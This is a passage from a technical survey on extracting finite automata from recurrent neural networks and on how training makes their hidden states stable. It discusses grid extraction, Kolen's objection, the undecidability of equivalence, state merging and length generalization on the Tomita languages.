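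For Tomita 5, the machine shrank from 21 states to seven, so most of the 21 were extractor errors caused by the coarse rounding. The network's hidden states formed no visible clusters, so the usual clustering methods would have been of little use. Blair and Pollack conclude that the language is probably regular, although only a third, finer grid could show whether seven is the final size. If it is, the network has not learned Tomita 5, because the procedure separates states only when some continuation distinguishes them, and Tomita 5 needs only four such states.

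The capped parity network shows that two grids can agree on the wrong automaton. If the grid points are 0.04 or 0.025 apart, each 0.01 step of drift rounds back to the same point, and both grids give the two-state DFA for parity. At spacings of 0.01 and 0.001, the machine has 201 states, and the test correctly shows that the network's language is regular but is not parity. Testing longer strings has a similar effect on L*, whose automaton for this network starts to grow only when the equivalence test includes strings longer than 101 symbols.

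The method is hard to apply to larger networks. With ten hidden units, a grid of 200 points per unit would have about $10^{23}$ points. Blair and Pollack do not claim that their method is efficient in higher dimensions.

### Kolen's rotating point

All these tests assume that there is a fact about which machine the network implements. Kolen disputes this, arguing that how the researcher divides up the hidden states determines what kind of machine the extraction produces. His example is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed.

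Suppose an observer checks the point at regular intervals and writes r if it is to the right of a line through the centre and l if it is to the left. If one turn takes 20 checks, the record alternates between ten r's and ten l's. The runs have other lengths at other speeds, but a run of r's and the following run of l's always form a block $r^n l^m$ in which $n$ and $m$ differ by at most one. No finite automaton can recognise the set of such blocks over all speeds, because it would have to count arbitrarily many r's. The language is context-free because a machine with a stack can recognise it.

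If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, r, c and l, the point moves exactly as before, but the blocks become $r^n c^m l^k$, with all three counts almost equal. One stack is not enough to compare three counts, so this language is context-sensitive, a more complex class.

The argument uses blocks from many points with different speeds, because one point at a fixed speed produces at most a few kinds of block. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993) removes this limitation with a single deterministic system, in which a chaotic part slowly changes the speed of rotation. Its record also looks context-free with two regions and context-sensitive with three. Kolen and Pollack conclude that neither the number of states nor the complexity class is an objective property of a physical system.

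*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) repeats the criticism that extraction usually depends on an artificial division of a continuous space, and says it is still unclear whether a network trained on a formal language can be reduced to the corresponding machine.

### Regions that the network fixes

The rotating point has no output, so every letter in the record comes from the observer. A network trained to classify strings, however, has a readout that labels any string accept or reject. By Kolen's definition of a state, two hidden states are equivalent if the readout gives the same labels after every continuation, which does not depend on how anyone clusters them. His objection therefore applies to methods that group hidden states by distance, but it is much weaker against L* or Blair and Pollack's procedure, which separate states only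 when their future labels differ.

Casey's theorem strengthens this reply for robust networks, because their regions do not depend on the researcher. Choosing smaller regions adds states that minimization removes, while choosing regions that cut across the network's own produces a visible conflict. In the parity network with the tanh rule, for example, any boundary between −0.9 and 0.9 gives the same two-state DFA. The string made of a 1, ten zeros and a 1 ends at 0.945, so a boundary at 0.96 groups it with the odd strings. But the network accepts this string and rejects the odd ones, so the mistake is visible in the readout. Casey's corrected corollary also rules out the other half of Kolen's example, because a network whose computation survives noise cannot recognise a language that is context-free but not regular.

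Much of the objection remains for a network that is not robust. The 201 states of the capped parity network have no margin for error, so a researcher may find 2 or 201 states, depending on the rounding, the grid and the length of the strings. The uncapped network has infinitely many classes, so the size of any finite machine extracted from it depends on where the researcher stopped.

The theorem also does not help establish that a given network is robust. Robustness depends partly on the kind of noise, since Maass and Sontag showed that under Gaussian noise no network can reliably recognise most regular languages. The reply to Kolen therefore works only after other evidence, such as a disturbance test or a proof about regions, has shown that the network resists the errors it will encounter.

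### Why testing cannot prove equivalence

A single string can prove that a network and an automaton disagree, but no finite set of strings can prove that they agree at every length unless the number of states in the network has a known limit. A researcher also has the network's weights, and might hope for a program that reads them and decides whether the network matches a given automaton. Marzouk notes that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether two DFAs match.

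*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that, for one common type of network, no program can decide in every case whether the network and an automaton are equivalent. The result covers recurrent language models with ReLU units and exact arithmetic, which assign each string a probability or other weight instead of a label. Such a network can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A program that decided equivalence could therefore also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given Turing machine ever stops, and no program can do that in every case.

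The construction uses strings of a single letter, a. At each step, the network carries out one more part of its simulation of a Turing machine. While the machine is running, the network gives probability ½ to another a and ½ to the end of the string, so a string of $n$ a's has probability $1/2^{n+1}$. A probabilistic automaton with one state assigns the same probabilities. If the machine stops, a unit in the network switches on and raises the probability of another a to 2/3. So the network and the automaton are equivalent exactly when the machine never stops. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) used a similar construction to prove that the equivalence of two recurrent networks is undecidable.

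No program can compute a distance between such networks and automata, because the distance would be zero exactly when they are equivalent, and no program can decide equivalence. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether their result holds for tanh and sigmoid units, and whether it holds when a DFA is compared with the set of strings whose weight reaches a given threshold. But the idea carries over directly to a ReLU network that accepts or rejects according to its hidden state. If the network rejects until the simulated machine stops and then accepts, it is equivalent to the DFA that rejects every string if and only if the machine never stops.

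They obtained further results for easier versions of the problem:

- **Strings up to length $m$.** Deciding whether the network and the automaton agree on these strings is possible but EXP-hard, which means that the time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The size here includes the number of digits in $m$, not $m$ itself. With a one-letter alphabet there are only $m+1$ strings to check, so the result is no obstacle to testing lengths up to 1,000.
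- **Approximate agreement.** Suppose the network's weights form a valid probability distribution. A program can then decide whether any string has probabilities that differ by more than $c$. It checks strings one by one until the remaining strings have a total probability below $c$ under both models, after which no larger difference is possible. This works for any computable activation function, but the number of strings can be enormous.
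- **Approximate agreement up to a given length.** This is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. The result holds even for networks that store each number in two bits, and it extends to LSTMs and GRUs.

The NP-hardness result is weaker evidence about extraction than it may seem, because the proof compares a network with a probabilistic, nondeterministic automaton and does not show that comparing a network with a DFA is equally hard. In the proof, strings represent assignments of true or false to the variables of a logical formula, and the automaton gives a string more probability the more clauses its assignment satisfies. The network gives all strings of the same length the same probability, so the difficulty comes from the automaton.

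Undecidability also depends on unlimited precision, because the simulated machine stores its whole memory in the digits of a few hidden numbers. With finite precision, a program could in principle compare a network with a DFA exactly, but the number of states to check is usually far too large. An undecidable problem can still have easy cases. For example, we can use the two regions of the tanh parity network to prove that it is right at every length, which takes a few lines of arithmetic on its update rule and no test strings.

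## How training makes states stable or leaves them unstable

Two networks can both label every test string correctly even though the hidden states for each automaton state form a tight group in one and spread out or drift slowly in the other. An extractor often needs more data for the second network or returns a larger automaton. Whether training produces the first kind of network or the second depends on how long training lasts, how large the initial weights are, whether there is noise, and which strings and labels the data contain.

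### Extraction by state merging

Merrill and Tsilivis studied the effect of longer training with an extractor based on state merging. They run the network on a small sample of strings and build a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for every prefix in the sample. Each state stores the network's label for its prefix and the hidden state after reading it. The tree reproduces the network's labels on the sample, but it has no loops and accepts nothing outside the sample. The extractor then merges two states if they meet two conditions:

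- Consistency: the network accepts both prefixes or rejects both.
- Similarity: the cosine similarity of the two hidden states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, is above $1-\kappa$.

A merged state keeps the transitions of both original states. Merging creates loops, so the automaton can now accept strings of any length. The last step is ordinary minimization.

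The consistency condition is weak because it compares only the labels of the two prefixes and ignores their continuations. In Tomita 4, a network accepts both 0 and 00, so only the similarity condition can separate them. The result depends mainly on how the network arranges its hidden states, so the method is useful for studying that arrangement.

On Tomita 2, the language of repeated 10s, the extracted automaton depended heavily on the threshold $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the extractor merged too many states and returned an automaton that accepts only the empty string. With $\kappa = 0.4$, the automaton was nearly minimal. With $\kappa = 0.01$, it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimization removed. A low threshold is therefore safer, because minimization can remove redundant states but cannot split states that were wrongly merged.

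Merrill and Tsilivis also prove when a threshold is safe. In a fully saturated tanh network with $d$ units, every unit is at 1 or −1, so two different hidden states differ in at least one sign. If each hidden state, scaled to length 1, lies within $\varepsilon$ of its saturated version, the extractor never merges two different saturated states as long as

$$\sqrt{\kappa} < \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - \varepsilon\right).$$

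Their networks had 100 units. For $\kappa = 0.01$, the value they normally used, the condition holds if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.03.

Cosine similarity does not depend on the size of the hidden state, which helps with some kinds of divergence. In a network with one hidden number, it depends only on that number's sign, so state merging recovers the two-state DFA from the parity network with multiplier 1.05. K-means with three centres failed on that network. On short strings, state merging also returns the two-state DFA for the capped parity network, so it misses the drift.

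### Equal accuracy after 2 and 20 passes

Merrill and Tsilivis trained Elman networks on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols for each Tomita language, with a label after every symbol. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on strings of 200 symbols within one or two passes through the data, but training continued for about 20 more passes.

On Tomita 6, the same network was 100% accurate after both 2 and 20 training passes, but after 20 the extractor needed far fewer sample strings to find a correct automaton. The other languages showed a similar pattern. For Tomita 1 to 6, the number of states before minimization also tended to fall as training continued, despite some sudden jumps. Tomita 7 was an exception, and even at the end of training the extractor found its minimal DFA in only three of five runs.

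Merrill and Tsilivis call this implicit merging. Training seems to bring the hidden states for one automaton state closer together after the labels are right. Earlier in training, the network may have had correct labels but spread-out hidden states, like the parity network with multiplier 1.05. It may also have had faults that appear only beyond 200 symbols. Merrill and Tsilivis did not disturb the hidden states or test much longer strings, so their result concerns how tightly the states are grouped, not whether they are stable.

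Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that weight growth could make a network's states both tighter and more stable as training continues. They found that the weights of their networks kept growing during training, and larger weights push tanh units further into saturation, where small errors shrink faster. They also speculate about a link to grokking, in which a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

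### Stopping at a perfect score

Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, found a similar effect with a different extractor. They trained networks on Tomita strings of up to 50 symbols and extracted automata by clustering. In one condition, they stopped training once validation accuracy had been 100% for five passes in a row.

| Network | Successful extractions after longer training | After early stopping |
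|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 8 of 10 | still possible, but with far more states |
| LSTM | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Simple recurrent network | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Many of the automata from the early-stopped networks were so large that minimizing them took a very long time. Mali and colleagues counted any extraction that took more than 1,500 seconds as unstable, so some of the failures may be due to computing time rather than a wrong automaton. For the second-order networks, minimization did not always produce the minimal DFA of the target language. Minimization never changes the language a DFA recognizes, so if it finished in those cases, the extracted DFA must have recognized a language other than the target.

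A difference of two successes in ten could easily be chance. But it is in the same direction as Merrill and Tsilivis's result, and together the two studies suggest that anyone planning to extract an automaton should keep training after the first perfect score.

Mali and colleagues also tested the networks on longer strings, of up to 400 symbols. The LSTMs averaged between 60% and 80% accuracy, depending on the language, while the second-order networks stayed at 98.5% or above, even though both types had perfect validation scores. The networks that were easier to extract automata from were also more accurate on long strings, but this comparison is between architectures and does not isolate the effect of longer training.

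### Why gradient descent merges states

Van Rossem and Saxe propose a mechanism by which hidden states merge in their parity network, which they trained on strings of up to 10 symbols. The training loss has no term that rewards merging, and two hidden states in a 100-dimensional space are unlikely to merge by chance.

Their explanation relies on the output changing continuously with the hidden state. Suppose two prefixes have nearby hidden states and should lead to the same output, but the network gets only the first one right. Moving the second hidden state towards the first moves its output towards the right answer, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by bringing the two states together. If some continuation requires different outputs for the two prefixes, the loss is instead lower when the states stay apart.

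To make this precise, van Rossem and Saxe treat the two hidden states as freely adjustable vectors, and the outputs after each continuation as freely adjustable functions that are nearly linear around the pair. In this model, the squared distance between the hidden states at the end of training is

$$D = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}.$$

Here $B$ measures how much the correct outputs for the two prefixes differ over the continuations in the training data. If the outputs differ at all, $D$ is above zero and the states stay apart. If they always agree, $B$ is zero and $D$ is the larger of $A$ and zero. The quantity $A$ is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations and with how strongly the outputs initially respond to changes in the hidden state.

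Agreement between the labels is therefore not enough for a merger. The remaining condition is roughly

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the architecture, $N$ is the number of shared continuations in the data, $m$ is the length of the shorter prefix, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. $G$ is the average factor by which the untrained update changes distances, and it is below 1 when the initial weights are small. In the parity data, $n$ is 0 because the prefixes themselves have labels. More data, smaller initial weights and longer prefixes then all favour merging. If $G$ is 0.1, for example, making both prefixes one symbol longer multiplies $G^{-m}$ by ten, while it only halves the number of continuations that fit within the maximum length.

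Van Rossem and Saxe tested this by varying the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on 30 strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50% (chance) to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. The number of automaton states fell at about the same point. Networks with too little data or too large initial weights had memorized their training strings as a tree, while the rest had a finite set of states.

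They also ruled out the simpler explanation that all the hidden states contracted together. Contraction would reduce the number of extracted states, because their extractor treats hidden states closer than a fixed distance as one state, but the average distance between hidden states grew throughout training.

The theory also explains why the tree grows at first. A hidden state after $n$ symbols depends on $n$ applications of the same update, so as the weights change, the hidden states for longer prefixes tend to move faster. Two hidden states that will eventually merge can therefore first move apart because one moves faster than the other. As predicted, pairs of prefixes with very different lengths more often separated before merging than other pairs did.

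Some pairs that could have merged did not. Short prefixes often kept their own hidden states, and the final parity automaton had many more than two states until minimization removed the redundant ones. A network can therefore generalize to long strings without a minimal set of states, as long as the set is finite.

If the mergers are exact, a finite automaton extracted from short strings can show that a network is right at every length. Suppose each state of the parity automaton is reached by a training string of at most 9 symbols. Adding a symbol gives a string of at most 10, which the network labels correctly, so every transition on 1 changes the output and every transition on 0 preserves it. The automaton therefore computes parity on all strings. The capped parity network would fail this check, because new values of $h$ keep appearing until length 101.

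In practice, the mergers are approximate. Van Rossem and Saxe count two hidden states as one if their distance is below 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. If the capped network drifted by 0.005 per zero instead of 0.01, this tolerance would join neighbouring values and hide the drift. The argument therefore applies to the network only if later updates don't enlarge the remaining differences. Their tests are evidence that this condition holds, at least for strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

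Replacing ReLU with tanh gave similar results, as did training on randomly generated regular languages whose automata had up to seven states. However, the theory covers only interactions between two nearby hidden states and leaves out noise and regularization.

### Noise that pushes units into saturation

Adding noise during training directly favors robust states. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* tests this with Elman networks of 20 tanh units. At each step during training, every unit's input includes Gaussian noise multiplied by that unit's previous output.

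Saturation protects a unit from this noise. Noise that raises the unit's input from 0 to 1 changes its output from 0 to 0.76, but noise that lowers the input from 5 to 4 changes the output only from 0.9999 to 0.9993. Training drives the units towards the flat ends of the curve because the loss is lower when outputs are reliable.

The networks also had a penalty on large weights, which pushes unneeded units towards zero. Ordinary noise would push those units away from zero again. Multiplying the noise by the unit's previous output avoids this, because a unit with zero output then receives no noise.

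Without noise, the output of a typical hidden unit covered the whole range from −1 to 1, but with noise it stayed at the two extremes. In a network trained on Tomita 3, only four of the 20 units remained active, and their patterns of 1 and −1 formed eight compact clusters. Each input symbol sent a whole cluster into a single other cluster or back into itself. The researchers could therefore read the transition table from the clusters without choosing a grid or resolving conflicts by a vote. Minimization reduced the eight states to the five states of the minimal DFA.

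In a second test, the researchers trained 20 networks for each language on strings of at most 100 symbols, then ran them on 100 strings of a million symbols each. Accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. An LSTM trained for comparison began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on Tomita 3, and much earlier on the language of strings that start with b and end with a.

The Tomita 3 result is weaker evidence than the string length suggests. Nearly every random string breaks the Tomita 3 rule within its first 100 symbols, after which the network only has to stay in the rejecting sink. If the million-symbol strings were random, the test mostly measured whether the network could hold that one state. The other language is a better test because the network has to retain the first symbol until the end. The comparison with the LSTM also doesn't isolate the effect of noise, since the two networks differ in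 architecture. The tanh networks that Chung and colleagues trained on groups reached length 1,000, the longest tested, so noise during training does not seem necessary for stability at such lengths.

The disturbance test gives more direct evidence. The researchers placed a network in one of its clusters, added Gaussian noise at levels of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and followed the hidden state through all strings of five symbols. For every starting cluster, the average distance from the correct cluster centre fell almost to zero within a few steps. This is the error correction that Casey's condition requires. The test does not show how large an error the network can correct, because the disturbances were small compared with the distance between clusters. That distance is at least 2, since any two clusters differ in the sign of at least one unit.

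### Building the states into the network

Another approach is to require a finite set of states from the start. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* (1994), describe a system called DOLCE, which puts a clustering step inside the network. They assume that the correct hidden state is always one of a finite set of vectors $c_i$ and that inaccurate weights have added Gaussian noise to it. After each symbol, DOLCE estimates the probability of each $c_i$ given the observed hidden state $h$ and replaces $h$ with the average

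$$\hat h = \sum_i c_i\, P(i \mid h).$$

As the training error falls, DOLCE lowers its noise estimate, so the average moves closer to the single most likely vector. A penalty in the training loss removes vectors the network doesn't need.

The clustering step prevents drift from adding up. If the capped parity network replaced $h$ with the nearer of 1 and −1 after every symbol, it would be correct at every length.

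Das and Mozer trained on 50 to 150 strings per Tomita language, none longer than 10 symbols, and tested on 3,000 strings outside the training set. DOLCE made fewer errors than either an ordinary recurrent network or a network whose hidden states they clustered only after training. They argue that clustering after training can fail because nothing has encouraged the hidden states to form natural groups. They do not give the lengths of the test strings, so the experiment shows better accuracy but does not measure how well DOLCE prevents drift.

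*State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang and Niepert, 2019) uses a similar step in GRUs and LSTMs. The network learns $k$ centroids together with its other weights, and after each recurrent update it replaces the hidden state with a weighted average of the centroids. A temperature setting controls how much weight the nearest centroid gets. Wang and Niepert prove that as the temperature approaches zero, such a GRU becomes equivalent to a DFA.

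Wang and Niepert applied this to GRUs with 50 centroids and recovered the minimal DFA for Tomita 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The networks used no more centroids than necessary. But they tried only the languages on which an ordinary GRU had reached 100% training accuracy within an hour, which excluded Tomita 5 and 6. Those are the two Tomita languages without a sink, and in both the network has to keep counting to the end of every string.

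The tests on long strings used balanced brackets, which are not a regular language. After training on brackets nested up to five deep, an ordinary LSTM had an error rate of 54% on strings nested 20 deep with up to 1,000 symbols. A version with centroids, whose gates could also read the LSTM's cell state, had an error rate of 2%, or 38% with a smaller training set. This version restricts the hidden state to the centroids but not the cell state, which the network can use to count open brackets. The tests therefore measure how well a network with additional memory generalizes to longer strings, not whether its finite states are stable.

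To build the states into a network, the researcher has to assume that a finite set is enough and provide at least as many vectors as the task needs. A network restricted to such a set cannot learn a language that requires unlimited counting unless it has some other memory. Researchers also learn less about ordinary training from the extracted automaton, because the architecture has imposed the finite set that an extractor would otherwise have to discover.

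### Training lengths and labels

The choice of training strings can determine whether a network learns one rule for all lengths. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, compared several training setups in more than 200,000 runs, mostly on addition modulo $m$. The runs used strings of either a single length or mixed lengths, and labels that gave either only the final answer or the running total after every symbol.

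The table gives results for addition modulo 3 with training strings of at most 20 symbols. The models are scored on strings of 40 symbols. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dense state-space model is affine, with a full matrix for each symbol and no added vector.

| Network | Length 20 only, final answer | Lengths 2 to 20, final answer | Length 20 only, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
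| LSTM | 0.12 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Dense state-space model | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both networks could learn the task at the training length in all three conditions. But when every training string has 20 symbols and only a final label, training does not require the hidden state to be usable at any other step, so the network can fit the data with a rule that works only after exactly 20 symbols. Training with mixed lengths or with labels after every symbol requires the same readout to work at many steps.

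These conditions also reduced the data needed to learn the task. The LSTM needed about 1,700 strings of length 20 with a final answer, 317 strings of mixed lengths, or 8 strings of length 20 with running totals.

Ebrahimi and colleagues use these data requirements to calculate a sharing factor, which measures how far a network shares one rule across lengths. They add up the examples needed to train a separate network for each length, then divide by the number needed to train one network on all the lengths together. A factor well above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. For LSTMs and dense state-space models, the factor was well above 1 when the label was the final answer or the running total. For transformers it was around 1 or lower, and it fell to 0.28 when they had to write out all the running totals after reading the string. The networks with high sharing factors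 were also the ones that generalized to longer strings.

These experiments measure only accuracy and data requirements. A high factor suggests that a network applies the same update at every step, but the capped parity network does that too and still fails at length 102. A test at twice the training length can easily miss drift this slow.

### Combining a string in fewer steps

Drift builds up with each update, so a network that makes fewer successive updates has less opportunity to drift. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) describes a network that combines neighbouring symbols in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until a single vector remains. A string of 500 symbols takes nine rounds instead of 500 updates.

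This works for regular languages because every substring has a definite effect on the states of a DFA. For parity, a substring either keeps the state or switches it. Two switches combine into a keep, and the overall result is the same however the network groups the effects. A DFA with finitely many states allows only finitely many effects, so a network that learns to combine them can process strings of any length. Pert and colleagues designed their network to favour combinations that do not depend on grouping.

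For 21 tasks, they trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. Their network averaged 100% accuracy on 18 tasks and between 96.0% and 98.5% on the other three. The table shows mean accuracy over three seeds for some of the tasks.

| Task | Elman | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Log-depth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 53.4 | 100 |
| Even Pairs | 77.4 | 100 | 52.2 | 100 |
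| Remembering the first of four possible symbols | 61.4 | 100 | 30.1 | 100 |
| Position on a ring after a series of moves | 100 | 60.3 | 25.8 | 100 |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 92.7 | 82.1 | 74.6 | 96.0 |

The Elman network's results illustrate how much depends on training. Its units can saturate, so it can hold any finite set of states. It was perfect on parity but still unreliable on Even Pairs, which only requires comparing the first symbol with the last. Its accuracy on Even Pairs had a standard deviation of 12 points across seeds.

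The three tasks that the log-depth network did not fully solve were bracket languages with nesting limits of 6, 8 and 12. When Pert and colleagues increased the maximum training length to 60 symbols for the first and 100 for the other two, accuracy rose to at least 99.9%. They attribute the earlier errors to gaps in the data, because short strings rarely contain some combinations that are common in long ones. This fault differs from drift, because a network can perfectly hold every state it has learned and still make errors on transitions that were missing from its training data.

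The log-depth results are also mainly about accuracy. Going from 40 to 500 symbols only increases the number of rounds from six to nine, so the test checks the stability of this network's vectors much less than it would for an ordinary recurrent network. Pert and colleagues found that the vectors for whole strings cluster according to the effect of the string, as expected if the network has learned a finite set of effects. But they did not disturb the vectors to see whether later rounds correct an error.
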